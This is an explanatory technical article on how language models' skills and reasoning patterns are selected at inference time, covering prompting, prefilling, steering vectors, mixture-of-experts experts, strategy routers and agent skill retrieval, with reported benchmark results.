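# Selecting skills and reasoning patterns in language models at inference time

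## Skills, reasoning patterns and the points at which they can be selected

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It can carry out many kinds of task, and it can usually approach a given task in more than one way. Inference-time selection means choosing which of these abilities and ways of reasoning a trained model uses on a given input while it produces output, without retraining it for that input. Some methods do this through the wording of the request, and others through the numbers the network computes to produce each word.

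A language model can answer a school problem directly or work it out in writing. In one such problem, a man travels at 12 km/h with the current of a river, the current runs at 2 km/h, and the model must find his speed against it. The direct reply is "8 km/h". Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, works the problem out in a transcript printed in *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026). It recalls that a current adds to a person's own speed, sets up v + 2 = 12, finds v = 10, and subtracts 2 to reach 8. It then proposes to check the answer and derives it three more ways. The transcript runs to 108 sentences and clauses.

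The long version is wasteful for the river problem, but not in general. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should LLMs Reason?*, ran the same models with an instruction to give only the answer and with the instruction "Let's think step by step". On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B scored 8.4% when it answered directly and 74.1% when it reasoned, using about 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 6. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense, direct answers did slightly better, at 75.5% against 72.5%. They did much better on graduate-level science questions, at 33.9% against 24.8%, although the reasoned answers averaged 767 tokens. With neither instruction, the model scored 75.7% on GSM8K, so it was already reasoning by default. Asking it to reason therefore brought no gain on GSM8K, and the gap between 8.4% and 74.1% came from telling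 it to give only the answer.

### How a model produces text

At each position in a text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. This is called next-token prediction. Everything the model writes becomes part of its input, so once it has written "v = 10", every later step can use that value.

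Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described their inner workings in a way that suits the study of steering. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts: an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back in:

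$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the list as it enters layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the attention and feed-forward parts add to it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, and each activation has 2,048 numbers. After the last layer, a final step converts the sum into a score for each possible next token.

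Layers pass information to later layers only by adding to a shared sum, so someone running the model can also add a term, which later layers will process as part of that sum. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations in this way to make some behaviour more or less likely.

Some transformers have a second point at which skills and reasoning patterns can be selected. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 per token.

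Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model. Further training on instructions and replies turns it into an ordinary assistant. A different kind of further training turns it into a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) represents the output as a trace R between an opening and a closing marker, followed by an answer A. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts, by distillation, which trains it to imitate the traces of another reasoning model, or by both.

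*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) compared five distilled reasoning models with five ordinary counterparts on 100 tasks. The reasoning models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences, while the others wrote 14.4. The reasoning models also spent a larger share of their sentences on backtracking, expressing uncertainty and trying out examples. Both groups spent about the same share on restating the task and on plain deduction.

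### Skills, behaviours and traits

A skill is the ability to carry out a kind of task, such as translating a word. Researchers can isolate some skills as vectors. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes earlier work that condensed a task from a few worked examples into a vector, usually called a function vector. Inserting this vector elsewhere made the model perform the same task.

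A reasoning behaviour is the function a step serves in a line of reasoning, such as backtracking, where the model drops one approach and tries another. "Reasoning pattern" is a looser term that also covers broad schemes such as deduction. A character trait is a manner that can affect the output on any task. One example is sycophancy, which *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines as putting the user's satisfaction first through praise and agreement.

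In the river problem, solving v + 2 = 12 takes a skill, checking the result is a behaviour, and congratulating the user on a clever question would be a trait. Methods developed for traits don't automatically suit behaviours, because a model can flatter the user constantly and still be showing the trait, but if it backtracked in every sentence it would never finish its answer.

### Labelling the steps of a trace

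Someone has to recognise a behaviour in the text to select it or check whether an attempt to select it worked. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng cut traces into sentences or clauses and give each piece one of six labels. The right-hand column below applies their definitions to the river problem.

| Label | What the step does | In the river problem |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Proposes how to proceed | "Let's set up an equation." |
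| Execution | Derives something new | v = 12 − 2 = 10 |
| Restatement | Repeats the problem or an earlier result | "The speed with the current is 12 km/h." |
| Fact | Brings in outside knowledge | A current adds to one's own speed. |
| Reflection | Checks, questions or revises earlier work | "Is that right?" |
| Conclusion | States a result or closes a subgoal | "So the answer is 8 km/h." |

The labels describe a step's role, whether or not the step is correct. That role can't be identified from wording alone, because the same equation can be a new result, a recalled formula or a repetition, depending on what came before. The word "Wait" doesn't reliably mark reflection either. Wang and colleagues found no marker of doubt in 29% of the reflection steps, and one in 13% of the execution steps. They therefore gave the labelling model, GPT-5.5, the full trace as context.

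It is still a single automatic judge, with no reported check against human labellers, and the distinction between planning and reflection is not always clear. For example, "Wait, let me check if I did that right", from the river trace, both expresses doubt and proposes a next step. Results that depend on this distinction deserve some caution.

In an older paper, *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked for four patterns: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (breaking a problem into parts) and backward chaining (working from the goal towards the givens). They chose these four because the patterns are easy to spot and differ from linear reasoning. In the six-way scheme, verification falls under reflection and subgoal setting under planning, while backward chaining has no label of its own.

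Other schemes are finer. *TRACES* (2026) asked a model to propose labels freely, merged the overlapping ones by hand and ended up with 13 or 14. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, derived the categories from the model's activations. They averaged the activations over each sentence, trained a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rewrites activations as a few active features) on the averages, and settled on between 5 and 15 categories depending on the model. When they retrained one of these networks from five random starting points, 93% of its features matched from run to run. This is decent evidence that the categories track something in the model, though researchers still have to choose how many to use.

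### What to evoke, when, and how strongly

To make the model check its answer to the river problem once and then stop, someone has to decide what to evoke (checking), when (after the first "8 km/h") and how strongly (enough for one check but not for three more derivations). Every method in this field involves these three decisions, even if some are left to the model.

The 2026 study by Venhoff and colleagues separates them experimentally. A base model generates the text while a reasoning model trained from it processes the same text. Where their next-token predictions differ, a classifier uses the reasoning model's activations to select a category of behaviour. The system then adds that category's steering vector to the base model's activations, at a strength set by another small network. On two maths benchmarks, this hybrid closed about 77% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning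 models, both for a pair with 1.5 billion parameters and for one with 32 billion.

The researchers then randomized either what the hybrid steered toward or when it steered. With a random category in place of the chosen one, it closed only 20–28% of the gap. Steering at random positions closed 28% of the gap for the large model but widened it by 8% for the small one. Random directions of the same length, applied at the right positions, harmed both models' performance.

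None of these tests removed the learned strength alone. But they show that strength is useless without a meaningful direction, since recovery was zero or below when only the strength was left intact. The case for treating strength as a separate decision is practical. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes people tuning it by trial and error, because too weak a push changes nothing and too strong a push degrades the output.

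An instruction such as "check your work" tells the model what to do but not when or how strongly to do it. The model determines these itself, and apparently not in a uniform way. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) found that a prompt strongly affects the activations of some tokens and barely changes others. By contrast, a steering vector added at a constant strength to every token does not vary with the token.

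### Where the choice can be made

The text is the most accessible place to select a skill or reasoning pattern. A user can ask for a plan, forbid explanations or write the first words of the trace. Anyone with access to the model's internals can also make the selection in the activations. Mixture-of-experts models also allow selection through the experts. Wang and colleagues use their six labels to find experts associated with a behaviour and switch them off.

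*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) also counts trained controllers, which pick a strategy for each input or step, as a separate line of work. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes their task as routing among direct answers, extended reasoning, planning, retrieval and search. Controllers are better seen as a way of choosing a strategy than as another point of intervention, since the choice still has to be applied through the model's text, settings or activations.

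Training sets the habits that underlie all of these methods. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) reserves the term "training-free" for methods that freeze the model's parameters and control reasoning only as it unfolds. Trained habits fall outside that definition, but they are the default that every other method has to work against. Sometimes training also provides the means of switching between reasoning patterns, as with a built-in thinking mode.

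*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard a default can be to change. The researchers assembled 200 short inferences by having Google's Gemini 3 Flash generate variations on a few seed examples and having annotators with expertise in logic choose which to keep. Some of the inferences are valid in formal logic but odd in ordinary speech, such as the one from "you are obliged to tell the truth" to "you are obliged to tell the truth or lie". The reasoning models were nearly perfect where logic and everyday judgement agree. Where the two differ, they tended to follow logic, and ordinary models built from the same base often came closer to everyday judgement when told to reason step by step.

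The researchers then told the models to judge by common sense, which moved every model toward the everyday answers. On a scale from +1 (always the formal answer) to −1 (always the everyday one), no model went below about −0.65, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models stayed near zero. The researchers assigned the everyday labels themselves, and readers could disagree with some of them.

Training also affects which behaviours are available to select. Across their full set of models, Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids closed about 76% of the gap when the reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning, and 11% when it was trained by distillation. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours the base model already had, while distillation adds new ones. They concede that their method may simply be worse at finding vectors for the distilled models.

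### Three measures of success

A claim that an intervention "works" can mean that the behaviour appears, that the answers improve, or that the effect transfers to inputs, tasks or models beyond those used to develop the method. Evidence for one of these is only weak evidence for the others.

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, separate the first two. They labelled 15,282 traces from 15 models and computed, for each behaviour b,

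$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent})$$

Reasoning models expressed uncertainty in 25–85% of their responses, depending on the benchmark, compared with 4–28% for ordinary models. Yet in the text-only models, accuracy was 13.9 percentage points lower for traces that expressed uncertainty than for those that didn't. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning had one of the highest lifts in these models, with 99.6% of traces correct when it was present and 20.0% when it was absent. Reasoning models showed this behaviour no more often than ordinary ones.

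That last contrast is probably inflated. The labelling model was given the correct answer, so its labels for whether confidence was justified may partly reflect whether the answer was right. Lift is also a correlation, and hard questions produce both doubt and errors. When Nyandwi and colleagues compared eight traces of the same question, expressing uncertainty was no longer associated with worse results in the reasoning model, while self-correction was associated with a gain of 27 points. Neither comparison shows the effect of forcing a model to use a behaviour. Wang and colleagues boosted the experts tied to particular behaviours, and accuracy did not reliably rise.

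Some of these methods transfer only partly to new datasets or models. The experts that Wang and colleagues linked to reflection on one dataset identified reflection on others with a score of 0.863, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect; for execution the score was 0.631. These scores show that the signal can be detected on other datasets, but not that the same edit would control the model there. Xia and colleagues applied one routing rule to seven models but tuned its thresholds for each, so the rule would need to be calibrated again before it could be used on a new model.

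## Asking for a reasoning pattern in words

Adding "check your answer before you finish" to the river problem changes the probability of every word the model then writes. For a question q and an instruction g, the model draws a trace R and an answer A from the distribution

$$P(R, A \mid q, g)$$

Changing the instruction changes the model's distribution over responses without changing its weights. Worked examples do this by giving the model a pattern to continue. If the prompt contains two problems solved by listing cases, the model is more likely to list cases for the third. In prefilling, someone writes the first words of the response and the model continues from there.

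These methods count as selection because they only make some of the patterns a model can already produce more likely than others. The question itself also affects these probabilities. For example, a number sequence makes the model likely to search for a rule, regardless of the instruction that comes with it.

### When the instruction doesn't suit the task

If a model uses deduction on a deductive puzzle after being told to, it is unclear whether the instruction made a difference. In *Compliance versus Sensibility*, Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) therefore also gave models instructions that conflicted with the task. They studied three types of reasoning: deduction, which applies a general rule to reach a conclusion that is certain; induction, which infers a rule from observations; and abduction, which looks for the most plausible explanation.

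The questions came from four datasets. In FOLIO, the model decides whether a claim follows from written premises, which requires deduction. In Sequence Pattern Recognition (SPR), it predicts the next number in a sequence, which requires induction. In αNLI, it reads the beginning and end of a story and chooses the more plausible of two middles, which requires abduction. In RECV, it decides whether evidence supports real claims from Wikipedia and Twitter. Human annotators marked each RECV question as needing deduction or abduction.

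Each prompt gave the model the role of a logician, named one type of reasoning and described how to carry it out. GPT-5.1 then classified the type of reasoning each response used, except that Gemini 3 Flash classified GPT-5.1's own responses. On 360 responses that people had also labelled, GPT-5.1 reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When prompted to use abduction on a FOLIO question, Llama-3.3-70B wrote that it was looking for the "most probable and simplest hypothesis", but it took the answer (Missoula is in Montana) directly from one of the premises. GPT-5.1 correctly classified this response as deduction, even though its vocabulary suggested abduction.

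Across all trials, 43.5% of responses used the suitable reasoning type even though the instruction named a different one, 18.6% followed an instruction to use an unsuitable type, and 5.7% used neither the suitable type nor the instructed one. In the remaining 32% or so, the instructed type was also the suitable one, and the model used it. If each question came equally often with each of the three instructions, the instruction conflicted with the task in two thirds of the trials, and in those the models used the suitable type about 65% of the time and followed the instruction about 28% of the time.

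Compliance rates for individual models ranged from 39% for Olmo 3 7B to 65.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, but a model that ignored every instruction and always used the suitable type of reasoning would still score 33%. Size did not reliably predict compliance, since Llama-3.3-70B complied less often than the 8B model. Turning on Qwen3's thinking mode made it use the suitable type more often and follow the instruction less often.

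Unsuitable instructions mostly did not reduce accuracy. On FOLIO, Llama-3.3-70B answered 69.0% of questions correctly when told to deduce, 67.8% when told to induce and 69.1% when told to abduce. Much of this stability probably comes from models ignoring the instruction. The table below covers only the conflicting trials. Each cell gives accuracy when the model ignored the instruction, then accuracy when it followed it.

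| Dataset | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 87% / 42% | 71% / 45% | 81% / 53% |
| SPR | 90% / 90% | 70% / 53% | 66% / 42% |
| αNLI | 87% / 90% | 83% / 78% | 81% / 80% |
| RECV | 89% / 86% | 83% / 85% | 81% / 81% |

Reasoning in the wrong way hurt these models' performance slightly on αNLI and RECV and a great deal on FOLIO. The comparison is only suggestive, because the questions on which the models complied may differ from those on which they did not.

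### Instructions about the trace and about the answer

It is hard to score whether a model used a given type of reasoning, so other researchers have tested instructions that a program can check. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) paired 300 questions in maths, science and common sense with six kinds of instruction, such as reasoning in Chinese, in capital letters or without commas. Six open reasoning models followed the instructions in only 15.6% of their reasoning traces. When they had to write out their reasoning in the main response under the same rules, they complied 57.3% of the time, so they could often reason within the rules.

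The best of the six, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, had a compliance rate of 25.0% in the trace and 78.7% in the response. None of the models produced a compliant trace in capitals or in JSON, a structured data format, though DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language. Telling a model that its first trace had broken the rule and letting it try again raised compliance by 16.6 percentage points on average, but no model reached 45%. Compliance was lower on datasets where a model got fewer answers right, so instructions are least dependable on hard problems.

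For final answers, the main evidence from 2025 is MathIF, a benchmark that Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. It adds one, two or three constraints, such as a word limit, a keyword or a fixed closing phrase, to each of 420 maths problems. Of 23 reasoning models, the best, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint in 50.71% of its responses. Adding the constraints also lowered its maths accuracy from 71.43% to 64.29%. Most of the other models lost accuracy too, although Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B gained about two points. Fu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which training for reasoning weakens instruction following, especially as traces grow longer.

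Later results complicate that trade-off. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) counted broken instructions across 13 models in business tasks that required answers based on retrieved documents. GPT-5, a reasoning model, broke the fewest (660), while DeepSeek-R1 broke 1,061. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) found that switching thinking on changed which constraints models met, which an overall score can hide. Qwen3 and Tencent's Hunyuan models got better at constraints that require counting or coordination across a whole answer, but worse at exact local ones, where a single stray token means failure.

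Newer models also have trouble following an instruction not to reason at all. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3. With thinking switched off or at its lowest setting, visible reasoning steps still appeared in 5% of responses to yes/no questions, 46% of responses to multiple-choice questions and nearly all responses to open-ended ones. Adding the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning" cut these shares to 0.1%, 5% and 62%. It also lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 points in the five models whose thinking could be switched off completely.

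The form of the question accounts for part of this resistance. Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of multiple-choice maths questions and tested Qwen3-32B on them with thinking off. The model replied with only its answer 10.5% of the time when given the original options, 62.5% of the time when asked to confirm or reject a proposed answer, and never when it had to produce the number itself.

Recent work on controlling traces, such as *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, is mainly about whether people can monitor models. It too finds that models follow instructions less well in their traces than in their answers.

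ReasonIF and MathIF measure how well models follow instructions about format, language and length. A model that can't keep commas out of its reasoning trace might still plan when asked, so these scores don't measure how often models follow instructions to use a particular reasoning pattern.

### Writing the model's first words

Prefilling bypasses some of this resistance because the model continues a pattern that has already begun instead of acting on a description of it. In early 2025, "s1: Simple test-time scaling" used an early version of this partway through a trace. It suppressed the marker that would have ended the trace of its reasoning model, s1-32B, and appended "Wait", which made the model continue and sometimes correct itself. This gives better control over when the model continues than over what it does next, since after "Wait" it can check its work, try a new approach or repeat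 itself. Some later controllers insert a more specific phrase at each step.

In their ICML paper *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used prefilling to switch a reasoning model to direct answers. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It scored 18.9%, while the Instruct version, which answers without a reasoning trace, scored 22.1%. The researchers then placed roughly the first three tokens of the Instruct model's answer at the start of the Thinking model's trace and let it continue. Its accuracy rose to 20.7%, and its median response length fell from 1,128 tokens to 477.

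The gain in accuracy is small, and the opening words may supply a little information as well as a style, because they came from a model that does better on the test. The change in length is better evidence that the reasoning pattern shifted.

Pushing a model in the same way lowers accuracy on problems that need working out. Lei and colleagues began the responses of the three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with "The answer is" and an unfinished answer box. With thinking switched off and no prefill, accuracy was 84% on both yes/no and open-ended questions. With the prefill, accuracy in the first box was 75% on yes/no questions and 33% on open-ended ones. Some responses contained reasoning inside the box, or gave an answer and then revised it, so prefilling can force an answer to come first without stopping the model from reasoning afterwards.

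A prefilled opening has to be supplied for every question, and its influence can fade as the response goes on. Mao and colleagues therefore trained the habit into the model. During reinforcement learning on 10,000 factual questions, the model produced some responses normally and others from a prefilled direct answer, and the training rewarded correct responses of both kinds. At the same time, they trained it on 10,000 maths problems without prefilling.

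The resulting model needs no prefill. When asked a factual question, it starts with an answer, tries alternatives if the question is hard, and stops when it settles on one. Its SimpleQA score reached 28.3%, and its score on AIME 2025, a maths competition, rose from 80.5% to 81.5%.

Half of the SimpleQA gain may not come from prefilling, because ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions reached 23.6%. A third version, trained with a written instruction to adapt its reasoning to the difficulty of the question, reached only 21.1%, and the instruction's effect on the model's behaviour gradually faded. In this experiment, prefilling a few words of the desired behaviour worked better than describing it, though the prefill and the instruction called for slightly different behaviour.

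### Does an ignored instruction mean an inseparable pattern?

In Tan and colleagues' conflicts, a model told to deduce abduced instead. It may have failed to comply for reasons other than being unable to deduce on that kind of question, so the result doesn't show that a model's reasoning patterns are bound to particular tasks.

A model that uses a different type of reasoning than requested may, for instance, have failed to register the instruction. Tan and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations. The probes recovered the requested type almost perfectly, even when the model went on to use another. The activations therefore contained the information, but this doesn't show that the model used it.

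The instruction may also have made little sense, because the deduction prompt states that the model has received a general rule, and a number sequence doesn't come with one. A model that looks for the rule first is doing what the question requires, as a careful person might. Its refusal to follow the instruction is therefore weak evidence about what it could do.

The researchers tested this more directly by steering Olmo 3 7B, their least compliant model. They computed the average difference in activations between compliant and non-compliant responses, matched for requested reasoning type and correctness, and added it to four middle layers. Compliance rose by up to 29%, including on αNLI questions where the instruction called for induction or deduction. At least some of the model's failures to follow the instruction could therefore be reversed without retraining.

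When the model was instructed to use abduction, stronger steering toward compliance lowered its accuracy, partly because it stopped putting its answer in the required tags. Steering away from compliance improved accuracy and made the model answer directly more often. The experiment combined steering with prompting, whereas some benchmarks compare the two.

Further training can also greatly improve compliance, at least with instructions about form. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B write a reasoning trace, replaced a token or two where the trace first broke the instruction, and let the model continue from there. They then trained the model on those replacements while keeping the rest of its output close to the original model's. Compliance on ReasonIF rose from 13% to 97%, while answer accuracy without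 the instructions fell only from 96% to 95%.

Some of their other tests come closer to reasoning patterns. A version trained on a fixed set of corrections went from 2% to 68% on instructions that were not in its training, such as comparing two approaches before choosing one. In a separate experiment, Yakovleva and colleagues taught the model to draft a response, review it against a constraint and revise it. The trained model completed this procedure in 92% of responses, while the untrained model never completed it on request. But of 631 first drafts that broke a constraint, the trained model flagged and revised only 18%.

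*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026) included requests such as "use deductive reasoning" in its training data. After training, Qwen3-8B's compliance with IFEval, a set of checkable instructions, rose from 39% to 76% in the reasoning trace but fell from 87% to 47% in the answer. Switching to a different set of small add-on weights for the answer restored its compliance there to 86%. The test instructions did not ask for particular types of reasoning, so these results don't show whether training can make a model deduce where it would normally abduce.

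Tan and colleagues also found that accuracy stays stable when the reasoning pattern is unsuitable, but memorised answers could explain this. If a model has memorised the answer, the reasoning it writes may not matter. This could happen on RECV, because a model may have learned whether a claim from Wikipedia is true before it is given the evidence. Stable accuracy would then be weak evidence that the model can solve a problem in more than one way.

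In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose a way to separate memory from ability. They force a model to answer without writing out its reasoning steps, both on the original questions and on reworded copies with different numbers but the same logic. A model that does better on the originals has probably memorised them, while equal scores suggest that it can work out the answer without written steps. Making the copies depends on changing numbers, so FOLIO, αNLI and RECV would need another method.

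Gemini 3 Flash scored about 90% on the number sequences whichever type of reasoning it was told to use, and did equally well when it followed an unsuitable instruction. Memorization is a poor explanation for this, because Tan and colleagues generated the sequences with a program. The model may have solved them internally and then written the requested kind of reasoning to fit its answer. If so, the instruction changed only the written explanation, not how the model solved the problem.

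## Routers that pick a strategy, a written skill or a thinking mode

A router chooses a strategy for each question separately, whereas a fixed instruction such as "check your work" applies even to questions it doesn't suit. The router uses features of the question, such as its length or a numerical summary of its wording, to pick one option from a list. The model then answers using that option. For the river problem, the options might be a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning and a short computer program, and a good router would pick the one that gives 8 km/h with the least computation.

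Some routers choose steering vectors, and mixture-of-experts models have routers inside their layers. The simplest routers work outside the network and change only how the model is prompted or run.

### How much a router could gain

A router can raise accuracy only if different questions need different options. The oracle gap measures the room for improvement. It compares the best single option, used throughout, with an imaginary router (the oracle) that picks a successful option whenever there is one. Let $c_{i,s}$ be 1 if strategy s solves question i and 0 if it doesn't. For n questions,

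$$\text{oracle gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_s c_{i,s} \;-\; \max_s \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} c_{i,s}$$

Suppose that, on a ten-question test, direct answers solve questions 1 to 6 and step-by-step reasoning solves questions 3 to 9. The best fixed choice is step-by-step reasoning, which scores 70%. The oracle solves questions 1 to 9 and scores 90%, 20 points higher. A real router that scored 80% would close half of that gap.

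Part of the gap between the best single strategy and a perfect router may be luck. If two strategies guess independently on yes/no questions, each scores about 50%, but at least one of them is correct on about 75% of the questions. The gap is 25 points, yet a router could not use any feature of the questions to predict which guess is correct. Adding more strategies widens the gap in the same way.

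### Choosing among six strategies

*Select-then-Solve* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap by running GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-30B-A3B under six strategies on 761 questions from ten benchmarks. In two of the strategies, the model answers in a single response, either directly or step by step. The other four let it search the web and run Python code. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using the tools, Plan-Execute writes a plan before acting on it, Reflection criticises and revises a first answer, and ReCode solves the problem by writing programs.

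The best strategy varied with both the task and the model. On GAIA, a set of questions that usually require a web search, ReAct raised GPT-5's accuracy from 28% to 72%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, an instruction to reason step by step lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 85% to 70% but raised Qwen3-30B's from 18% to 64%.

These differences don't come from reasoning patterns alone. Much of the improvement on GAIA must come from web search, although tools don't help under every strategy. Asked for the second-largest rice producer in 2023, GPT-5 wrongly answered India under Reflection, even after ten tool calls. Under ReAct, it correctly answered China after five. The details of each implementation may matter too. Gemini scored 82% on the MATH500 maths problems with direct answers and 12% with ReAct, a suspiciously large drop. Failures like this can also widen the oracle gap, because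 a strategy that breaks on one benchmark is a poor fixed choice.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a small classifier as the router for each model. Its inputs were 1,536 numbers that an embedding model produced from the wording of each question, plus 22 simpler features, such as the question's length and the benchmark it came from. The classifier learned to predict the cheapest strategy that had solved each training question. The table shows accuracy on the 229 questions held back for testing.

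| Model | Always direct | Best fixed strategy | Trained router | Model chooses | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 62.4% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.5% | 55.5% | 61.0% | 56.8% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.8% | 50.7% | 54.6% | 42.4% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.9% | 32.8% | 32.8% | 27.5% | 56.8% |
| Average | 47.6% | 50.3% | 53.1% | 46.7% | 68.9% |

On average, the router beat the best fixed strategy by 2.8 points, or about 15% of the oracle gap. The paper's headline figure, a recovery of up to 37% of the gap, is for Gemini with a slightly different classifier, and its baseline is direct answering rather than the best fixed strategy. The two baselines are equal for Gemini, but for GPT-5, using the best fixed strategy as the baseline lowers the recovery from 31% to 17%. GPT-5's gain of 1.8 points over its best fixed strategy is also only about four questions.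 The saving in tokens is clearer, since GPT-5 used about 7,000 per question with the router and 14,000 when it always used ReAct.

The "Model chooses" column shows the results when each model picked its own strategy without training. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this works only for GPT-5. Their text gives its score as 67.1%, but their results table gives 60.3%, the same as for direct answers, so the evidence that it works for GPT-5 is weak. Qwen3-Max did worse than with direct answers. It chose ReAct for 42% of the questions, including some that needed no tools, so a model that can carry out a strategy on request may still be bad at choosing when to use it.

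The router was tested on new questions from the same ten benchmarks that supplied its training questions. Much of the gain may come from recognising the benchmark, since a classifier that used only the 22 simple features, including the benchmark's identity, averaged 52.1%, one point below the full router. These results therefore don't show how the router would perform on kinds of task it wasn't trained on.

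Xia and colleagues take their features from the beginning of the model's own response instead. The model writes up to 64 tokens with no instruction about how to reason, and the router measures its uncertainty at each one. The measure is entropy,

$$H_i = -\sum_v p_i(v)\log p_i(v)$$

where $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token v at position i. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours one token and high when many are plausible. Tasks on which step-by-step reasoning helps tend to show falling entropy, so the router chooses step-by-step reasoning when entropy falls clearly and a direct answer when it rises clearly. Otherwise the model continues without a special instruction. The more the entropy jumps around from token to token, the stronger the trend has to be.

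Across 15 benchmarks and seven models, this saved 16–55% of tokens at similar accuracy. The most accurate version also generates a direct answer as a fallback and uses the correct answer to choose between the two responses, which nobody could do in practice. That step raises accuracy by up to 4.9 points, so the token savings are better evidence for the router than the highest accuracy scores. The basic rule needs no training beyond its thresholds. Xia and colleagues' optional trained router learned from a tenth of every benchmark, so its main results, too, are on kinds of tasks it had already seen.

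### Choosing a written skill

Software agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, can have thousands of written skills to choose from. A written skill, or agent skill, is a file of instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts and reference material, that the agent loads when it is relevant. "Skill" here means a document rather than an ability in the model's weights, though a good document can help the model use such an ability.

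Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, put the name and a short description of every installed skill in the prompt. The model reads this list and decides which files to open. *The Router Within* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works less well as the library grows. The descriptions take up space and draw attention away from the task, and a short description often omits the detail the model needs to choose. Codex limits the list to 2% of the text the model can take in and trims the rest. The paper also cites earlier work in which accuracy fell with the logarithm of the number of skills, so each doubling of the library reduced accuracy by about the same amount. An unsuitable skill can also make an agent perform worse than it would with none.

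A separate search model can keep the list out of the prompt, but it may understand the task less well than the agent does. Chen and colleagues instead built a router, GAVEL, that draws the choice from the agent's own activations. Their main version uses Qwen3-32B and leaves its weights unchanged. When someone installs a skill, the model reads the file once, and a trained linear map turns the activation of each token, taken about 70% of the way through the layers, into a short vector called a key. A second map turns each token of the current task into a query. The score of task token i for skill s is its best match with any key in the file:

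$$m_i(s) = \max_j \; q_i \cdot d_j^{\,s}$$

Here $q_i$ is the query and $d_j^{\,s}$ is the key for token j of the skill. Each task token then votes for the few skills it matches best. Voting works better than averaging over all tokens because only a few words in a task indicate the right skill, and in a long text the average would mostly reflect the other words.

The votes produce a shortlist of about nine skills, which the model then examines more closely. It reads each file followed by the task, and the router combines three numbers:

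$$S = g + \alpha L + \gamma V$$

The vote score is g. L measures how predictable the wording of the task becomes once the skill is in the model's context. V compares the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" in answer to whether the skill provides what the task needs. GAVEL loads the skill with the highest total. Ranking the shortlist by the yes/no judgement alone gave worse results on every benchmark.

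The two trained maps are essential. When Chen and colleagues matched skills using the model's existing attention keys instead, the right skill ranked first in 0.1% of cases, compared with 91.8% with the maps. The activations contain the information needed to choose a skill, but the model's own attention does not rank thousands of separately read files.

Of the routers described here, GAVEL has the strongest test on unfamiliar material. The researchers trained its maps once, on synthetic requests paired with skills from public repositories, then used them unchanged on other libraries. One of these, SRA-Bench, has 26,262 entries, most of them web pages not written for agents. GAVEL beat the best alternative there by 13.4 points, with a language model judging whether the chosen skill suited the task. Its lead was 8.6–21.9 points on simulated agent sessions in which the need for a skill arose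 partway through. On Eval-Core, a set of 75 realistic task files, its lead was at most 2.7 points.

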